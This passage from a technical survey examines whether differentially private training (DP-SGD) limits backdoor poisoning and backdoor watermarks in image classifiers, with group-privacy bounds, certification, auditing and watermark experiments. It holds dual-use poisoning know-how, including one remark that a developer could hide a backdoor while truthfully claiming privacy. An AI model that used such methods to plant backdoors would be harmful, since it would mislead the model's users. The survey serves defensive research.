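At least one experiment contradicts the simple model. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) reports almost no attack success on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 with about 500 stamped images. Training ran for 50 passes in batches of 512, which makes q√T about 0.72. Even with σ = 5.6, a value from some of the paper's other tests, the model gives a ratio of about 64 and predicts that the backdoor will survive.

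Part of the explanation is probably that clean images counteracted the stamped ones during training. All 500 stamped images came from one class, and another 4,500 images of that class kept their correct labels. Razmi and colleagues trained only the final layers, using features from a fixed network pretrained on ImageNet. The trigger was a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, or 1.6% of the image, so the fixed network may have produced very similar features for stamped and clean images.

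Suppose the patch changes the features by a tenth of their length. Then only about a tenth of each poisoned gradient concerns the patch, and the ratio falls from 64 to about 6. Gradients from the clean images oppose most of the rest. The trigger also has little effect on the output when it appears on a new image, because the network multiplies its weights by a small change in the features. The attack may therefore fail even though the push is larger than the noise.

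It is also unclear how well 500 stamped images would have worked without privacy. Razmi and colleagues report a 98.1% success rate for ordinary training, but they used 2,500 stamped images. If ordinary training with 500 had produced a much weaker backdoor, private training would have had less to remove.

The experiments also show that the formula omits the effects of the learning rate and the clipping norm. Both cancel out of the ratio, yet both affected how well the attack worked, even at a fixed noise level. Razmi and colleagues suspect that with a low learning rate, strong noise and a small clipping norm, the network hardly learned the normal images but kept the repeated trigger. They did not test this explanation, though it would fit the model's prediction for shared triggers.

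## How much protection does the privacy guarantee prove?

The privacy guarantee covers every attack through the training data, including attacks nobody has tried yet, though it weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned records. At ε = 1, one poisoned record can have very little effect, but five could in principle have almost any effect. Attacks with a shared trigger often use hundreds of poisoned records, so the guarantee alone proves no protection against them.

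### From one record to many

Suppose an attacker inserts k poisoned records into a dataset. Take any outcome of training, such as "the network labels this stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign", and let p₀ be its probability after private training on the clean data. Inserting the records one at a time produces a chain of datasets, each differing from the next by one record. Each insertion multiplies the limit on the probability by e^ε and adds δ. After two insertions the limit is e^ε(e^ε p₀ + δ) + δ, and after k insertions

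$$p_k\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}\,p_0+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

This property is called group privacy, and Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, state it in this form. If a clean private network makes the attacker's chosen error 1% of the time and δ = 0, the limits are:

| Poisoned records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
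|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 55% | none |
| 5 | 1.6% | none | none |
| 20 | 7.4% | none | none |
| 50 | none | none | none |

"None" means that e^(kε)p₀ exceeds 100%, which happens once k is larger than about 4.6/ε. Applying the guarantee to the opposite outcome still gives a limit of 99.3% for five records at ε = 1, but this is too high to help a defender. For e^(kε)p₀ to stay below 100% with 500 stamped images, which make up 1% of CIFAR-10, ε would have to be below about 0.009. The private networks described so far had ε between about 1 and 8.

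The δ term is negligible for small groups of records but grows exponentially with group size. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it adds 0.03 percentage points to the bound on an outcome's probability for four records and 95 points for 12. Under this guarantee, 12 records could therefore make an outcome likely even if it never happens after clean training.

The guarantee also depends on how changes to the dataset are counted. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) treats two datasets as neighbours if one has a single extra record, because this definition gives the tightest analysis of DP-SGD. Under this definition, altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. If an attacker relabels k images in place, the limit that applies is therefore the looser one for 2k records.

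Averaging the inequality over many test images gives the same limit for the expected attack success rate. p₀ is then the rate at which clean private networks give the attacker's label to the triggered images.

The guarantee proves more about trigger sets, because the network has to learn their items one by one. With ten classes and random labels, adding one item to the training data can raise the average chance that the network predicts its assigned label from 10% to at most 27% at ε = 1, 74% at ε = 2 and 96% at ε = 3, ignoring δ. This limit applies even with the rest of the trigger set in the dataset, so it also limits the average over the whole set, whatever its size. The limit holds only if the owner includes each item once and samples it like any other record. If the owner inserts k copies, the limit for a group of k applies instead.

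### Limits on what an attacker can gain

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a more general version. They give each possible trained model θ a cost C(θ), which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. The attacker tries to minimise the expected cost J, averaged over the randomness in training. If D is the clean dataset, D̃ differs from it in at most k records, and δ = 0, then

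$$J(\tilde D)\ge e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D)\ \text{ if } C\ge 0,\qquad J(\tilde D)\ge e^{k\varepsilon}J(D)\ \text{ if } C\le 0 .$$

If the cost is −1 when a backdoor works and 0 when it fails, the second inequality becomes the limit e^(kε)p₀. The general form also allows costs that measure partial success, such as the distance between the trained parameters and a target the attacker has chosen.

An attacker must therefore poison at least ln(τ)/ε records to cut a positive expected cost by a factor of τ. At ε = 0.1, a tenfold cut takes at least 24 records. When δ is above zero, Ma and colleagues' theorem requires the cost to have a maximum and gives a weaker guarantee. With enough poisoned records, it no longer rules out an expected cost of zero. For a cost between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, 12 records are enough if ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

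Ma and colleagues then attacked private versions of logistic regression and ridge regression, which are models with a single layer of weights. Their method chooses k training records and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce the attacker's expected loss. For privacy, the training procedure added noise either to the objective or to the finished parameters. The experiments therefore did not involve DP-SGD or neural networks.

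On a dataset of 317 artificial points with ε = 0.1, Ma and colleagues varied the number of altered points, k, from 20 to 100, and the attacks worked better as k grew. Altering ten points had only a small effect. When the attacker wanted to move the parameters to a chosen target, the attacker's expected loss fell from 3.43 with ten altered points to 1.20 with all 317. In another test at ε = 1, the attacker altered 100 of 1,598 records of red wines so that the model would overrate a poor wine, which reduced the attacker's loss substantially. The theorem allows a reduction by a factor of up to e^100 here, so it offers no protection.

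In all of these experiments, the attacks achieved less than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that better attacks or a tighter theorem could close the gap. The gap is much larger in Razmi and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10, where about 500 stamped images had almost no effect at ε = 1, although group privacy sets no limit in that case. The lack of a limit is therefore a poor predictor of an attack's effect, and whether privacy defends against attacks in practice is a separate question.

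### The comparison is with a clean private model

Group privacy compares private training on poisoned data with private training on clean data. Because the comparison doesn't include ordinary training, it cannot show that switching to DP-SGD will reduce an attack's success rate.

The baseline p₀ can also be high. For example, the clean network in the experiment mentioned earlier classified 6.1% of dogs as cats. If a private network has the same baseline, two poisoned records at ε = 1 can raise the rate to at most 45%, compared with 7.4% when the baseline is 1%. Private training usually lowers accuracy, which may raise the baseline for some pairs of classes. In the extreme case, an algorithm that outputs a random network regardless of its data is perfectly private and unaffected by poison, but the network is useless.

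An attacker may also choose a trigger that fools clean networks. In that case p₀ is high before any poisoning, and the guarantee does not prevent the attack because it only limits how much poisoning can raise the success rate.

### Certificates for single predictions

Group privacy proves less protection than training actually provides, because it summarises training with a single pair (ε, δ) and uses the worst case at each of the k steps. Newer methods analyse the whole group of poisoned records at once, and use the result to certify that those records cannot change the predicted label of a particular test image.

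*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this approach to DP-SGD. The defender trains many networks on the same data with fresh randomness each time, and takes the label that most of them give. Let p_A be the share of runs that give the most common label and p_B the share that give the runner-up. For an attacker who can add or remove up to R records, let δ_R(ε) be the smallest δ for which training satisfies the privacy inequality at that ε. The function δ_R is a privacy profile. After poisoning, the winner's share is at least

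$$\max_{\varepsilon}\;e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_A-\delta_R(\varepsilon)\big),$$

and the runner-up's share is at most

$$1-\max_{\varepsilon}\;e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1-p_B-\delta_R(\varepsilon)\big).$$

If the first number is larger than the second, no set of R changes can alter the vote. The defender can choose the best ε for each test image because the profile contains every valid pair of ε and δ. The paper also analyses each split of the R changes into additions and removals separately, and proves that this gives stronger certificates than using a single profile for all splits.

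The paper fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, using batches of 128, a noise multiplier of 3 and eight passes through CIFAR-10 or MNIST. It found that with this much noise, each training step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q, where q is the chance that a record enters a batch. Over T steps, telling poisoned training from clean training is about as hard as telling apart two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres Rq√T/σ apart. This distance is the ratio of push to noise from the simple model of DP-SGD, with R in place of k, but here it limits the effect of R records whatever they contain.

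For CIFAR-10, the distance is about 0.048 per poisoned record. If 99% of clean runs agree on a label and the rest all choose the same alternative, the vote is safe against about 48 poisoned records, or 0.1% of the dataset. If only 90% agree, it is safe against about 26. The same training has a privacy budget of roughly ε = 0.15 at δ = 0.00001, and basic group privacy would certify the 99% vote against only about 25 records. Analysing the group directly therefore nearly doubles the protection in this example, though it still falls far short of 500 records.

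The paper reports certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote labels correctly and for which the certificate holds. It plots this share against the number of poisoned records and gives no single headline figure. The certificates weaken with more training passes, since each pass gives the poisoned records another chance to affect the model. The paper also lists lower accuracy as one of the method's drawbacks.

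A strong certificate also takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to train hundreds of networks, although this can be done in parallel. Even if 500 networks all agree, a standard 99% confidence interval only establishes that the true share of networks that agree is at least 98.9%.

Deep Partition Aggregation is a competing method that does not require differential privacy. It splits the dataset into, say, 100 parts, trains one network on each and takes a vote. An inserted record affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. With 100 parts, 50 poisoned records could change half of the votes, so no certificate can cover that many. The paper compares its DP-SGD certificates with this method on both datasets.

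A full backdoor attack also adds a trigger to the test image. To cover this, the paper adds random noise to the test image as well, and certifies that the label stays the same when very small changes to the image are combined with poisoned training data. Some of the MNIST experiments allow a total change of length 0.2, whereas turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The bright patches used in BadNets far exceed the permitted change. For a visible trigger, a defender can still certify the vote on the image with the trigger already added, but this helps only if clean networks label that image correctly.

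These proofs are easy to get wrong. A group of r records can move the sum of the clipped gradients r times as far as one record can. According to the same paper, Liu and colleagues had earlier assumed that the group could move it no further than one record could, so their certificates overstated the protection. In federated learning, similar certificates count malicious clients instead of records.

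### Using backdoors to measure privacy

The group privacy inequality also works in reverse. If k poisoned records raise the probability of some outcome from p₀ to p_k, and δ = 0, then

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p_k}{p_0}.$$

If two poisoned records raise an outcome's probability from 1% to 60%, then ε must be at least ln(60)/2, or about 2.05. If the developer claimed ε = 1, either the proof or the software is wrong. Testing a privacy claim this way is called auditing.

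Jagielski and colleagues used backdoors to audit DP-SGD. They trained 500 networks on clean data and 500 on poisoned data, and chose the threshold on the network's output that best separated the two groups. They then trained another 500 of each, counted how many in each group crossed the threshold, and estimated the two crossing probabilities cautiously to allow for chance. Even if the threshold separates all 1,000 new networks correctly, this procedure can show only that ε is at least 4.54 with one poisoned record, at 99% confidence.

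Ordinary backdoors performed poorly as audits. With a white square of 5 by 5 pixels as the trigger, the highest lower bound on ε for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, was 0.11, even though the network was trained with clipping but no noise, where the true ε has no finite limit. On CIFAR-10, where the networks used fixed pretrained features, the same kind of backdoor never gave a bound above zero. Jagielski and colleagues explain that ordinary poison relies on large gradients, and clipping removes that advantage.

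They therefore designed ClipBKD, an attack whose poisoned example works with small gradients. They placed the example along the direction in which the ordinary training images vary least and gave it the label that a pretrained model considered least likely. Clean data barely change the network in this direction, so even a small change caused by the poisoned example is noticeable. They inserted one, two, four or eight identical copies and kept the best result. ClipBKD is closer to one repeated trigger-set item than to a patch that works on new images.

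On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, ClipBKD gave a lower bound of 0.46 when the proven ε was 4. An earlier type of attack, which guesses whether a given record was in the training data, gave 0.04. The results on Fashion-MNIST also depended heavily on the network's starting parameters. These are the lower bounds for a small network with a clipping norm of 1:

| Proven ε | Same starting parameters every time | Random starting parameters |
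|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| No noise | 4.54 | 0.42 |

Accuracy on the training data was between 96% and 98% throughout. Random starting parameters make clean networks differ more from one another, which makes the effect of the poison harder to detect. With random starts and no noise, the lower bound was 0.10 at a clipping norm of 0.5 and 0.79 at a norm of 2. Standard proofs for DP-SGD don't account for random starts or a small clipping norm, which may be one reason private training resists attacks better than its ε implies.

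A low audit result doesn't prove that training is private, because a better attack might give a higher one. But audits do limit how much further the proven ε can be reduced. Earlier theoretical work had reduced it for DP-SGD by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with the simplest analysis. In most of the settings that Jagielski and colleagues audited with ClipBKD, the proven ε was less than 12.3 times the audit result, so another 1,000-fold reduction is impossible in those settings.

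### Auditing in 2025 and 2026

Auditing now takes less computation and is more precise. Many auditors plant thousands of test examples, called canaries, in a single training run and measure how each one affects the noisy gradients. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) planted 10,000 canaries in a run with a proven ε of 6.56. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) tests the privacy claim during training, and detected a version with no privacy protection before one run had finished. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) obtained lower bounds between 63% and 84% of the theoretical limit. It also caught programming errors, such as doubling the number of training steps without increasing the noise.

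The auditor in these tests has more power than someone who can only poison data, because the auditor sees every training step and often inserts artificial gradients instead of records. *Beyond Membership* (2025) found that audits using canaries that resemble real training data can understate the leakage, and that their results depend on the learning rate, the clipping norm and the number of steps. Still, Modi and colleagues report that audits have come within about 30% of the proven ε in a broad range of settings, including some where the auditor plants an image and sees only the final network.

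Modi and colleagues also ran audits of this more realistic type. They planted one example, trained 200 networks with it and 200 without, and estimated ε from the final networks. They then repeated the audits with a filter that removes the training examples with the most extreme gradients after each pass. For small convolutional networks with a proven ε of 10, the estimates were:

| Planted example | MNIST | MNIST, filtered | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, filtered |
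|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClipBKD | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Image altered to fool the network | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |

Of the planted examples, the mislabelled image is the most similar to an item in a trigger set. A budget of ε = 10 allows a network to memorise such an image almost perfectly, but the estimated ε on CIFAR-10 was only 0.47, which corresponds to changing a probability by a factor of about 1.6. All the networks started from the same parameters, which probably made the planted examples easier to detect than they would be in normal use.

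The filter discarded 10% of CIFAR-10 over the course of training, and in the ClipBKD test it lowered accuracy only from 71.0% to 70.9%. Modi and colleagues prove that the filter leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged, because it scores each example using only that example and the privately trained network. The proven ε was therefore 10 with and without the filter, but the measured leakage differed greatly. Either the filtered networks are more private than the proof shows, or current audits miss some of the leakage.

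Like other recent auditors, Modi and colleagues estimated ε by trying many thresholds on the same networks and extrapolating from a Gaussian curve. They warn that both shortcuts can inflate the estimates, which are then not always valid lower bounds. They also note that an estimate for a group of k canaries doesn't formally convert into an ε for one record. Jagielski and colleagues could divide by k because their main formula assumes δ = 0, but even then the result is only a lower bound.

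### Tampered pretrained models

Audits with planted images often find less leakage than the proofs allow, but a large ε is still risky when developers don't trust the source of the pretrained model. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows that a supplier who tampers with a model before release can make later private fine-tuning leak almost as much as the proof permits, even if the supplier can only query the finished model. Feng and Tramèr conclude that budgets above about ε = 8 are unsafe in this situation.

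The guarantee still holds, because it applies to any starting parameters. Developers lose the extra protection they had observed, which nobody had proved. The guarantee covers only the records used in fine-tuning, so it does not limit a backdoor already in the pretrained model.

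## Can a backdoor watermark survive private training?

Training on a trigger set under DP-SGD, along with the rest of the data, usually damages the watermark badly. The owner may still be able to identify a stolen model, because that takes far fewer correct answers on the trigger set than an intact watermark gives. The owner can also avoid most of the damage by training on the trigger set without differential privacy, which need not weaken the privacy guarantee for the other records.

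### Planting and checking a watermark

To plant their trigger set, Adi and colleagues either trained a new network on the ordinary data and the trigger set together or continued training a finished network on both. Putting more trigger images in each batch gives the watermark more weight but slows training.

Some owners use a shared trigger instead. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes watermarks made by adding a logo or a fixed noise pattern to ordinary images and giving them all the same label. The owner can check for such a watermark by stamping new images.

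When the owner counts a suspect model's matching labels, the test should rarely flag a model that was not copied. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) call this requirement integrity in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*. A dishonest owner could also run arbitrary images through someone else's model and present its answers as a watermark. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), which adapts Adi and colleagues' method to another type of classifier, guards against this. The owner generates the images and random labels from a secret key, and registers a cryptographic commitment to them (such as a timestamped hash) before releasing the model.

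### Szyller and Asokan's experiment

Szyller and Asokan tested whether a trigger set survives DP-SGD. Each trigger set had 100 randomly labelled images from a different dataset than the network's main training data. They used clothing images for networks trained on MNIST's digits, digits for those trained on Fashion-MNIST's clothing, and traffic signs for those trained on CIFAR-10. Private training used ε = 3 and a clipping norm of 1, with δ = 0.000001 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.00001 for CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks for each combination of dataset and ownership method.

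They declared a conflict if watermark accuracy, the share of trigger images given their assigned labels, fell by more than 30 percentage points. They also checked that adding the watermark did not lower test accuracy by more than 10 points compared with private training alone. The average results were:

| Dataset | Watermark accuracy, ordinary training | Watermark accuracy, private training | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, private training |
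|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 36% | 99% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99% | 30% | 87% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 12% | 82% | 38% |

All the networks in the table had a watermark. Private training lowered their accuracy on ordinary test images by only one or two points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it lowered watermark accuracy by 61 points on MNIST and 69 on Fashion-MNIST.

The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret. A network that classifies only 38% of test images correctly has learned little about ordinary photographs, so its failure to learn traffic signs with random labels is not surprising. Szyller and Asokan chose this network because it could support all the ownership methods they wanted to compare, and they acknowledge that other approaches to private training are more accurate. One of these approaches trains a small classifier on fixed image features. They expect this classifier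 to lack the capacity for a watermark, but they did not test this.

Subtracting the 10% expected by chance from watermark accuracy gives a rough estimate of the average memorisation score, which fell from 0.87 to 0.26 on MNIST, from 0.89 to 0.20 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.87 to 0.02 on CIFAR-10. DP-SGD suppressed the watermark much more than its privacy guarantee requires, since at ε = 3 the guarantee only limits watermark accuracy to about 96%.

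### Is memorisation the reason?

Szyller and Asokan attribute the damage to the trigger set's reliance on memorisation. They also combined private training with two other ways of proving ownership, which helps test this explanation.

One of them was radioactive data, a method for marking a dataset. The owner makes imperceptible changes to some of the training images (10% in this experiment) and leaves their labels correct. The changes shift the images' features towards a few chosen directions. A network trained on the marked images should fit them better than the unmarked originals, so the owner measures how much lower its loss is on the marked versions. Szyller and Asokan required a difference of at least 0.01:

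| Dataset | Loss difference, ordinary training | Loss difference, private training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.284 | 0.091 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.191 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.202 | 0.19 |

Private training weakened the mark but left it easy to detect. Szyller and Asokan, who had expected a conflict here too, attribute the mark's survival to many marked images pushing the network in the same direction, as the simple model of push against noise would also predict. The privacy guarantee does not rule this out. *Radioactive data* (2020), which introduced the method, points out that the guarantee weakens for groups of records. CIFAR-10 had about 5,000 marked images.

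However, the two cases differ in several ways. There were thousands of radioactive images and only 100 trigger images, and the radioactive images had correct labels. The measurements also differ, since a loss difference can reveal an influence too small to change any predicted label. A cleaner test would use the same 100 foreign images in both cases, with random labels in one and a single shared label in the other.

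In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) suggest another reason why radioactive data survived: the marked images are relatively similar to the rest of the training data. Both explanations may be correct. The researchers' flowchart for predicting which protections conflict wrongly predicted a conflict in this case, because they had assumed that private training weakens any mark planted through the training data.

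They also treat the conflict between private training and backdoor watermarks as settled, citing Szyller and Asokan rather than repeating the experiment. But their own watermark was a white patch on 10% of the training images, all with one target label. Because those images share a trigger, Szyller and Asokan's results for 100 randomly labelled images do not show that private training would remove the watermark.

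The other ownership method was dataset inference, which does not plant a backdoor. It relies on a network responding differently to its training images than to new ones. The owner measures how far an image has to change before the network's prediction changes, and trains a classifier to tell the distances for training images from those for test images. If the suspect model's distances match the pattern for training images, the method flags it as stolen. Private training did not prevent detection, as the p-value (the probability of evidence at least this strong if the model were not stolen) was below 10⁻³⁰ with or without it.

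This is compatible with the memorisation explanation, even though dataset inference also relies on what a network retains from its training data. Szyller and Asokan split CIFAR-10 into two random halves and trained a network on each. Dataset inference wrongly flagged the second network as a copy of the first, with a p-value of 10⁻¹², although the two had no training images in common. It was therefore detecting something other than memorised images, and there is no reason to expect private training to remove that.

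Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, offers a better comparison. Szyller and Asokan tested it with the same ownership methods and found the reverse of the results for private training. Watermark accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%, while the loss difference for radioactive data fell to 0.003 or less. The trigger set held up better than radioactive data here, so its weakness under DP-SGD seems to be specific to that kind of training. The most likely cause is the trigger set's reliance on individual examples.

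*Anti-Neuron Watermarking* (2021) provides more direct evidence that watermarks and memorisation are linked. It estimated Feldman's memorisation scores for a user's data before and after watermarking, and the scores rose. The watermarks were signatures that users add to their own data to detect unauthorised training, so the result may not apply equally to trigger sets.

### How many correct answers are enough?

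A fall of 30 points is a reasonable sign of damage, but the owner mainly needs to know whether the remaining answers could be a coincidence. Szyller and Asokan give a formula for this. Suppose there are n trigger images and m classes, and the suspect model returns s of the assigned labels. The probability that an innocent model would return at least s of them is

$$P=\sum_{i=0}^{n-s}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}\right)^{i}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-i},$$

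where i is the number of wrong answers. With 100 images and ten classes, an innocent model gets 10 right on average. Szyller and Asokan do not report this probability for their privately trained networks. Putting their average results into the formula gives:

| Correct labels out of 100 | Where the number comes from | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | CIFAR-10, private training | 30% |
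| 30 | Fashion-MNIST, private training | about 2 in 100 million |
| 36 | MNIST, private training | about 3 in a trillion |

The watermarks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST lost about two-thirds of their accuracy but would still identify the model beyond reasonable doubt. The CIFAR-10 watermark would be useless as evidence. The probability falls below one in 1,000 at 21 correct labels and below one in a million at 28.

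These are averages, and on Fashion-MNIST the standard deviation was 5 points, so a network two standard deviations below the average would return only 20 correct labels. An innocent model would return at least that many about once in 500 checks.

The calculation assumes that an innocent model has a one-in-ten chance of matching each label, independently of the others. This holds if the owner drew the labels uniformly at random and the suspect model was trained without any information about them. It holds even if the model's predictions are biased. A model that classifies every traffic sign as a truck will still match only a tenth of the labels on average, because the labels are random.

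Shafieinejad and colleagues use the same chance level but justify it by assuming that a model's predictions will be random on images with no true label. This is less safe because if an owner chose the labels by hand and labelled round signs "ball", innocent models might match those labels more often than one time in ten. The commitment scheme described earlier avoids this problem too, because it fixes random labels in advance.

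The owner must also allow for the number of models checked when setting the threshold. With a threshold of 21 correct labels, checking 1,000 innocent models would produce nearly one false accusation on average. With a threshold of 28, the chance of any false accusation among them would be below one in 1,000.

A damaged watermark can withstand fewer further losses, which matters because thieves often alter the models they steal. Ngo and colleagues describe how fine-tuning (further training on new data) can erode backdoor watermarks, and Shafieinejad and colleagues removed some completely using only public data. A watermark that starts with 97 correct labels can lose 69, while the private MNIST watermark, which starts with 36, can lose only eight and still have the 28 needed to make a chance match a one-in-a-million event.

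### Looser settings

Szyller and Asokan tried to repair the watermark by changing the privacy budget, ε, and the size of the trigger set. Watermark accuracy rose with ε but stayed below 50% at all three values they tested. They considered even a 1.5-fold increase in ε too permissive.

Accuracy was higher on larger trigger sets, and lower with 25 images than with 100. The watermark still conflicted with private training on all three datasets at every size tested. The effect of size is slightly puzzling under the memorisation explanation, because items with random labels should not help one another, so adding more should not raise the average. Szyller and Asokan do not explain the effect.

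### Training the watermark without privacy

A more successful repair was to use DP-SGD for the ordinary training data only. Szyller and Asokan trained the trigger set with a separate, ordinary optimiser, which did not clip its gradients or add noise to them. The results were:

| Dataset | Watermark accuracy, all data private | Watermark accuracy, trigger set not private | Test accuracy, trigger set not private |
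|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36% | 97% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 99% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12% | 67% | 39% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this restored the watermark completely. Szyller and Asokan still counted CIFAR-10 as a conflict because its watermark accuracy of 67% was far below the original 97%. By the verification formula, however, a model without the watermark has about a 1 in 10⁴² chance of getting 67 labels right, so the owner could still easily identify the watermarked model.

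With the repair, the CIFAR-10 network's watermark accuracy rose from 12% to 67%, while its test accuracy hardly changed, at 39%. The network could therefore memorise most of the trigger set even though it had learned little about ordinary images and DP-SGD was still adding noise to the parameters in every private step. This suggests that most of the damage to the watermark came from clipping the trigger images' own gradients and adding noise at a level meant to hide them. However, the separate optimiser may also have given the watermark more weight in training, which would exaggerate the difference.

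### Does the privacy guarantee survive the repair?

Szyller and Asokan question whether the repaired models are still (ε, δ)-private. DP-SGD protects data by restricting every update to the parameters, and the repair adds unrestricted updates. But they note that developers commonly pretrain a model on public data without privacy and then fine-tune it privately, and they suggest that the trigger set may not need protection. They leave open whether the repaired models are private.

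The definition of differential privacy gives a fairly clear answer for the ordinary records. Let D and D′ be two versions of the private dataset that differ in one record, and let T be a trigger set chosen without using either. Suppose a private stage of training produces parameters θ, and a watermarking stage then changes them to h(θ, T). For any set S of possible final networks, let S\* be the set of all parameters θ for which h(θ, T) is in S. Then

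$$\Pr[h(\theta_D,T)\in S]=\Pr[\theta_D\in S^*]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_{D'}\in S^*]+\delta=e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[h(\theta_{D'},T)\in S]+\delta .$$

The watermarking stage never uses the private data, so it cannot reveal anything about a record that θ did not already reveal. Duddu and colleagues rely on this post-processing property when they say that defences applied after private training use none of the privacy budget. Alternating between private steps and watermarking steps is also fine, because the accounting for DP-SGD already allows each private step to start from parameters that depend on earlier steps.

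The ordinary records therefore keep the same ε and δ, under two conditions. First, the trigger set must not come from the private data. Traffic signs from a public dataset are fine, but if a hospital used patients' scans as trigger images, those patients would lose their protection. Second, the watermarking steps must use nothing from the private data except the current parameters. For example, the proof would no longer apply if the software normalised the trigger images with exact averages of private images. A watermark that slows down ordinary learning could still use more of the privacy budget indirectly, by making extra private steps necessary.

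A network can be differentially private with respect to its ordinary training data and still contain a perfectly memorised trigger set. Privacy and memorisation conflict when DP-SGD treats the trigger images like any other records. A malicious developer could therefore plant a backdoor in the same way as a watermark and truthfully advertise a strong privacy guarantee for everyone else's data.

### Watermarks outside the private model

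Another way to avoid the conflict is to make the thief's network memorise the watermark. Duddu and colleagues tested a watermark that alters 0.2% of the answers a model gives to queries. If a thief trains a copy on those answers, the copy also learns the false labels, and the owner can check for them. The original model can be fully private, because it does not have to memorise anything unusual.

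On Fashion-MNIST, with ε = 1.36, the copies returned all of the altered labels. The other test used UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the model sorted by whether the person was under 30. With ε = 2.89, the copies returned 79% of the altered labels, compared with 78% when the original model was not private. Copies with no watermark returned 13%. The results, from five runs on each dataset, show no sign that private training of the original model harms this kind of watermark.

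The method gives honest customers a few wrong answers, and it doesn't help if someone steals the model file instead of training a copy on the model's answers. A thief who trained the copy with DP-SGD would probably damage the watermark in the way that Szyller and Asokan observed, but also make the copy less accurate.

Two designs keep the watermark out of the trained parameters. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) connects a separate circuit in parallel with the network. The circuit determines the output if an input carries a valid digital signature from the owner, and otherwise the network does. Fine-tuning the network leaves this watermark intact, but a thief who trains a new model on the network's answers does not copy it. *NWaaS* (2025) describes a watermarking service that leaves the deployed model mathematically equivalent to the original and needs none of its training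 data. The owner creates the triggers from a secret key. Both designs should be compatible with DP-SGD, since neither requires the network to learn a trigger set during private training.

### Proving ownership through leaked data

Some ownership tests use memorisation of the ordinary training data as evidence. They rely on membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a particular example was in a model's training set. If a suspect model reveals information about the owner's private dataset, that model was probably derived from the owner's. In *VeriDIP*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023) worked out how differential privacy limits such a test.

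They measure leakage by the attack's advantage, which is the share of training examples it correctly identifies minus the share of other examples it wrongly identifies as training data. With δ = 0, the advantage is at most e^ε − 1. If the owner tests n training examples and n others, the p-value is therefore at least

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\sqrt n}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}}\right),$$

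where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the attack's output on the two groups. For CIFAR-10 with n = 10, Hu and colleagues calculate a minimum p-value of 0.156 at ε = 0.1, so no attack could prove ownership with that few examples. At ε = 0.5 the minimum is about 10⁻¹⁴, which is no obstacle in practice.

Their experiments followed the same pattern. At ε = 0.1, the test could not verify any of the models. At ε = 0.5, five training examples were enough to identify the CIFAR-10 model, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴. Hu and colleagues chose these examples by training 100 extra networks to find which ones most affected a network's predictions. Models that had barely overfitted were harder to identify. On a dataset of health records, identifying a copy trained on the model's answers took 55 examples at ε = 1 and 175 at ε = 0.5.

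These models may not have been as private as stated. Hu and colleagues report a test accuracy of 84.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, only about two points below their ordinary model. Other private networks had lower accuracy despite weaker privacy guarantees. Szyller and Asokan's reached 38% at ε = 3, and Papernot and colleagues' reached 66.2% at ε = 7.53. Hu and colleagues also describe the clipping threshold as a limit on "batch gradients". If their software clipped the gradient of the whole batch instead of each example's gradient, the stated ε would not hold, and the models could have memorised far more than it allows.

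*Membership is Ownership* (2026) applies this approach to diffusion models, which generate images, and combines the evidence from a set of examples by comparing the suspect model with reference models. But the approach conflicts with privacy more fundamentally than a trigger set does. An owner can train on a trigger set separately because its images need no protection, whereas these tests work only if the model leaks information about the records that private training is supposed to protect.

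## What did private training do to image backdoors in experiments?

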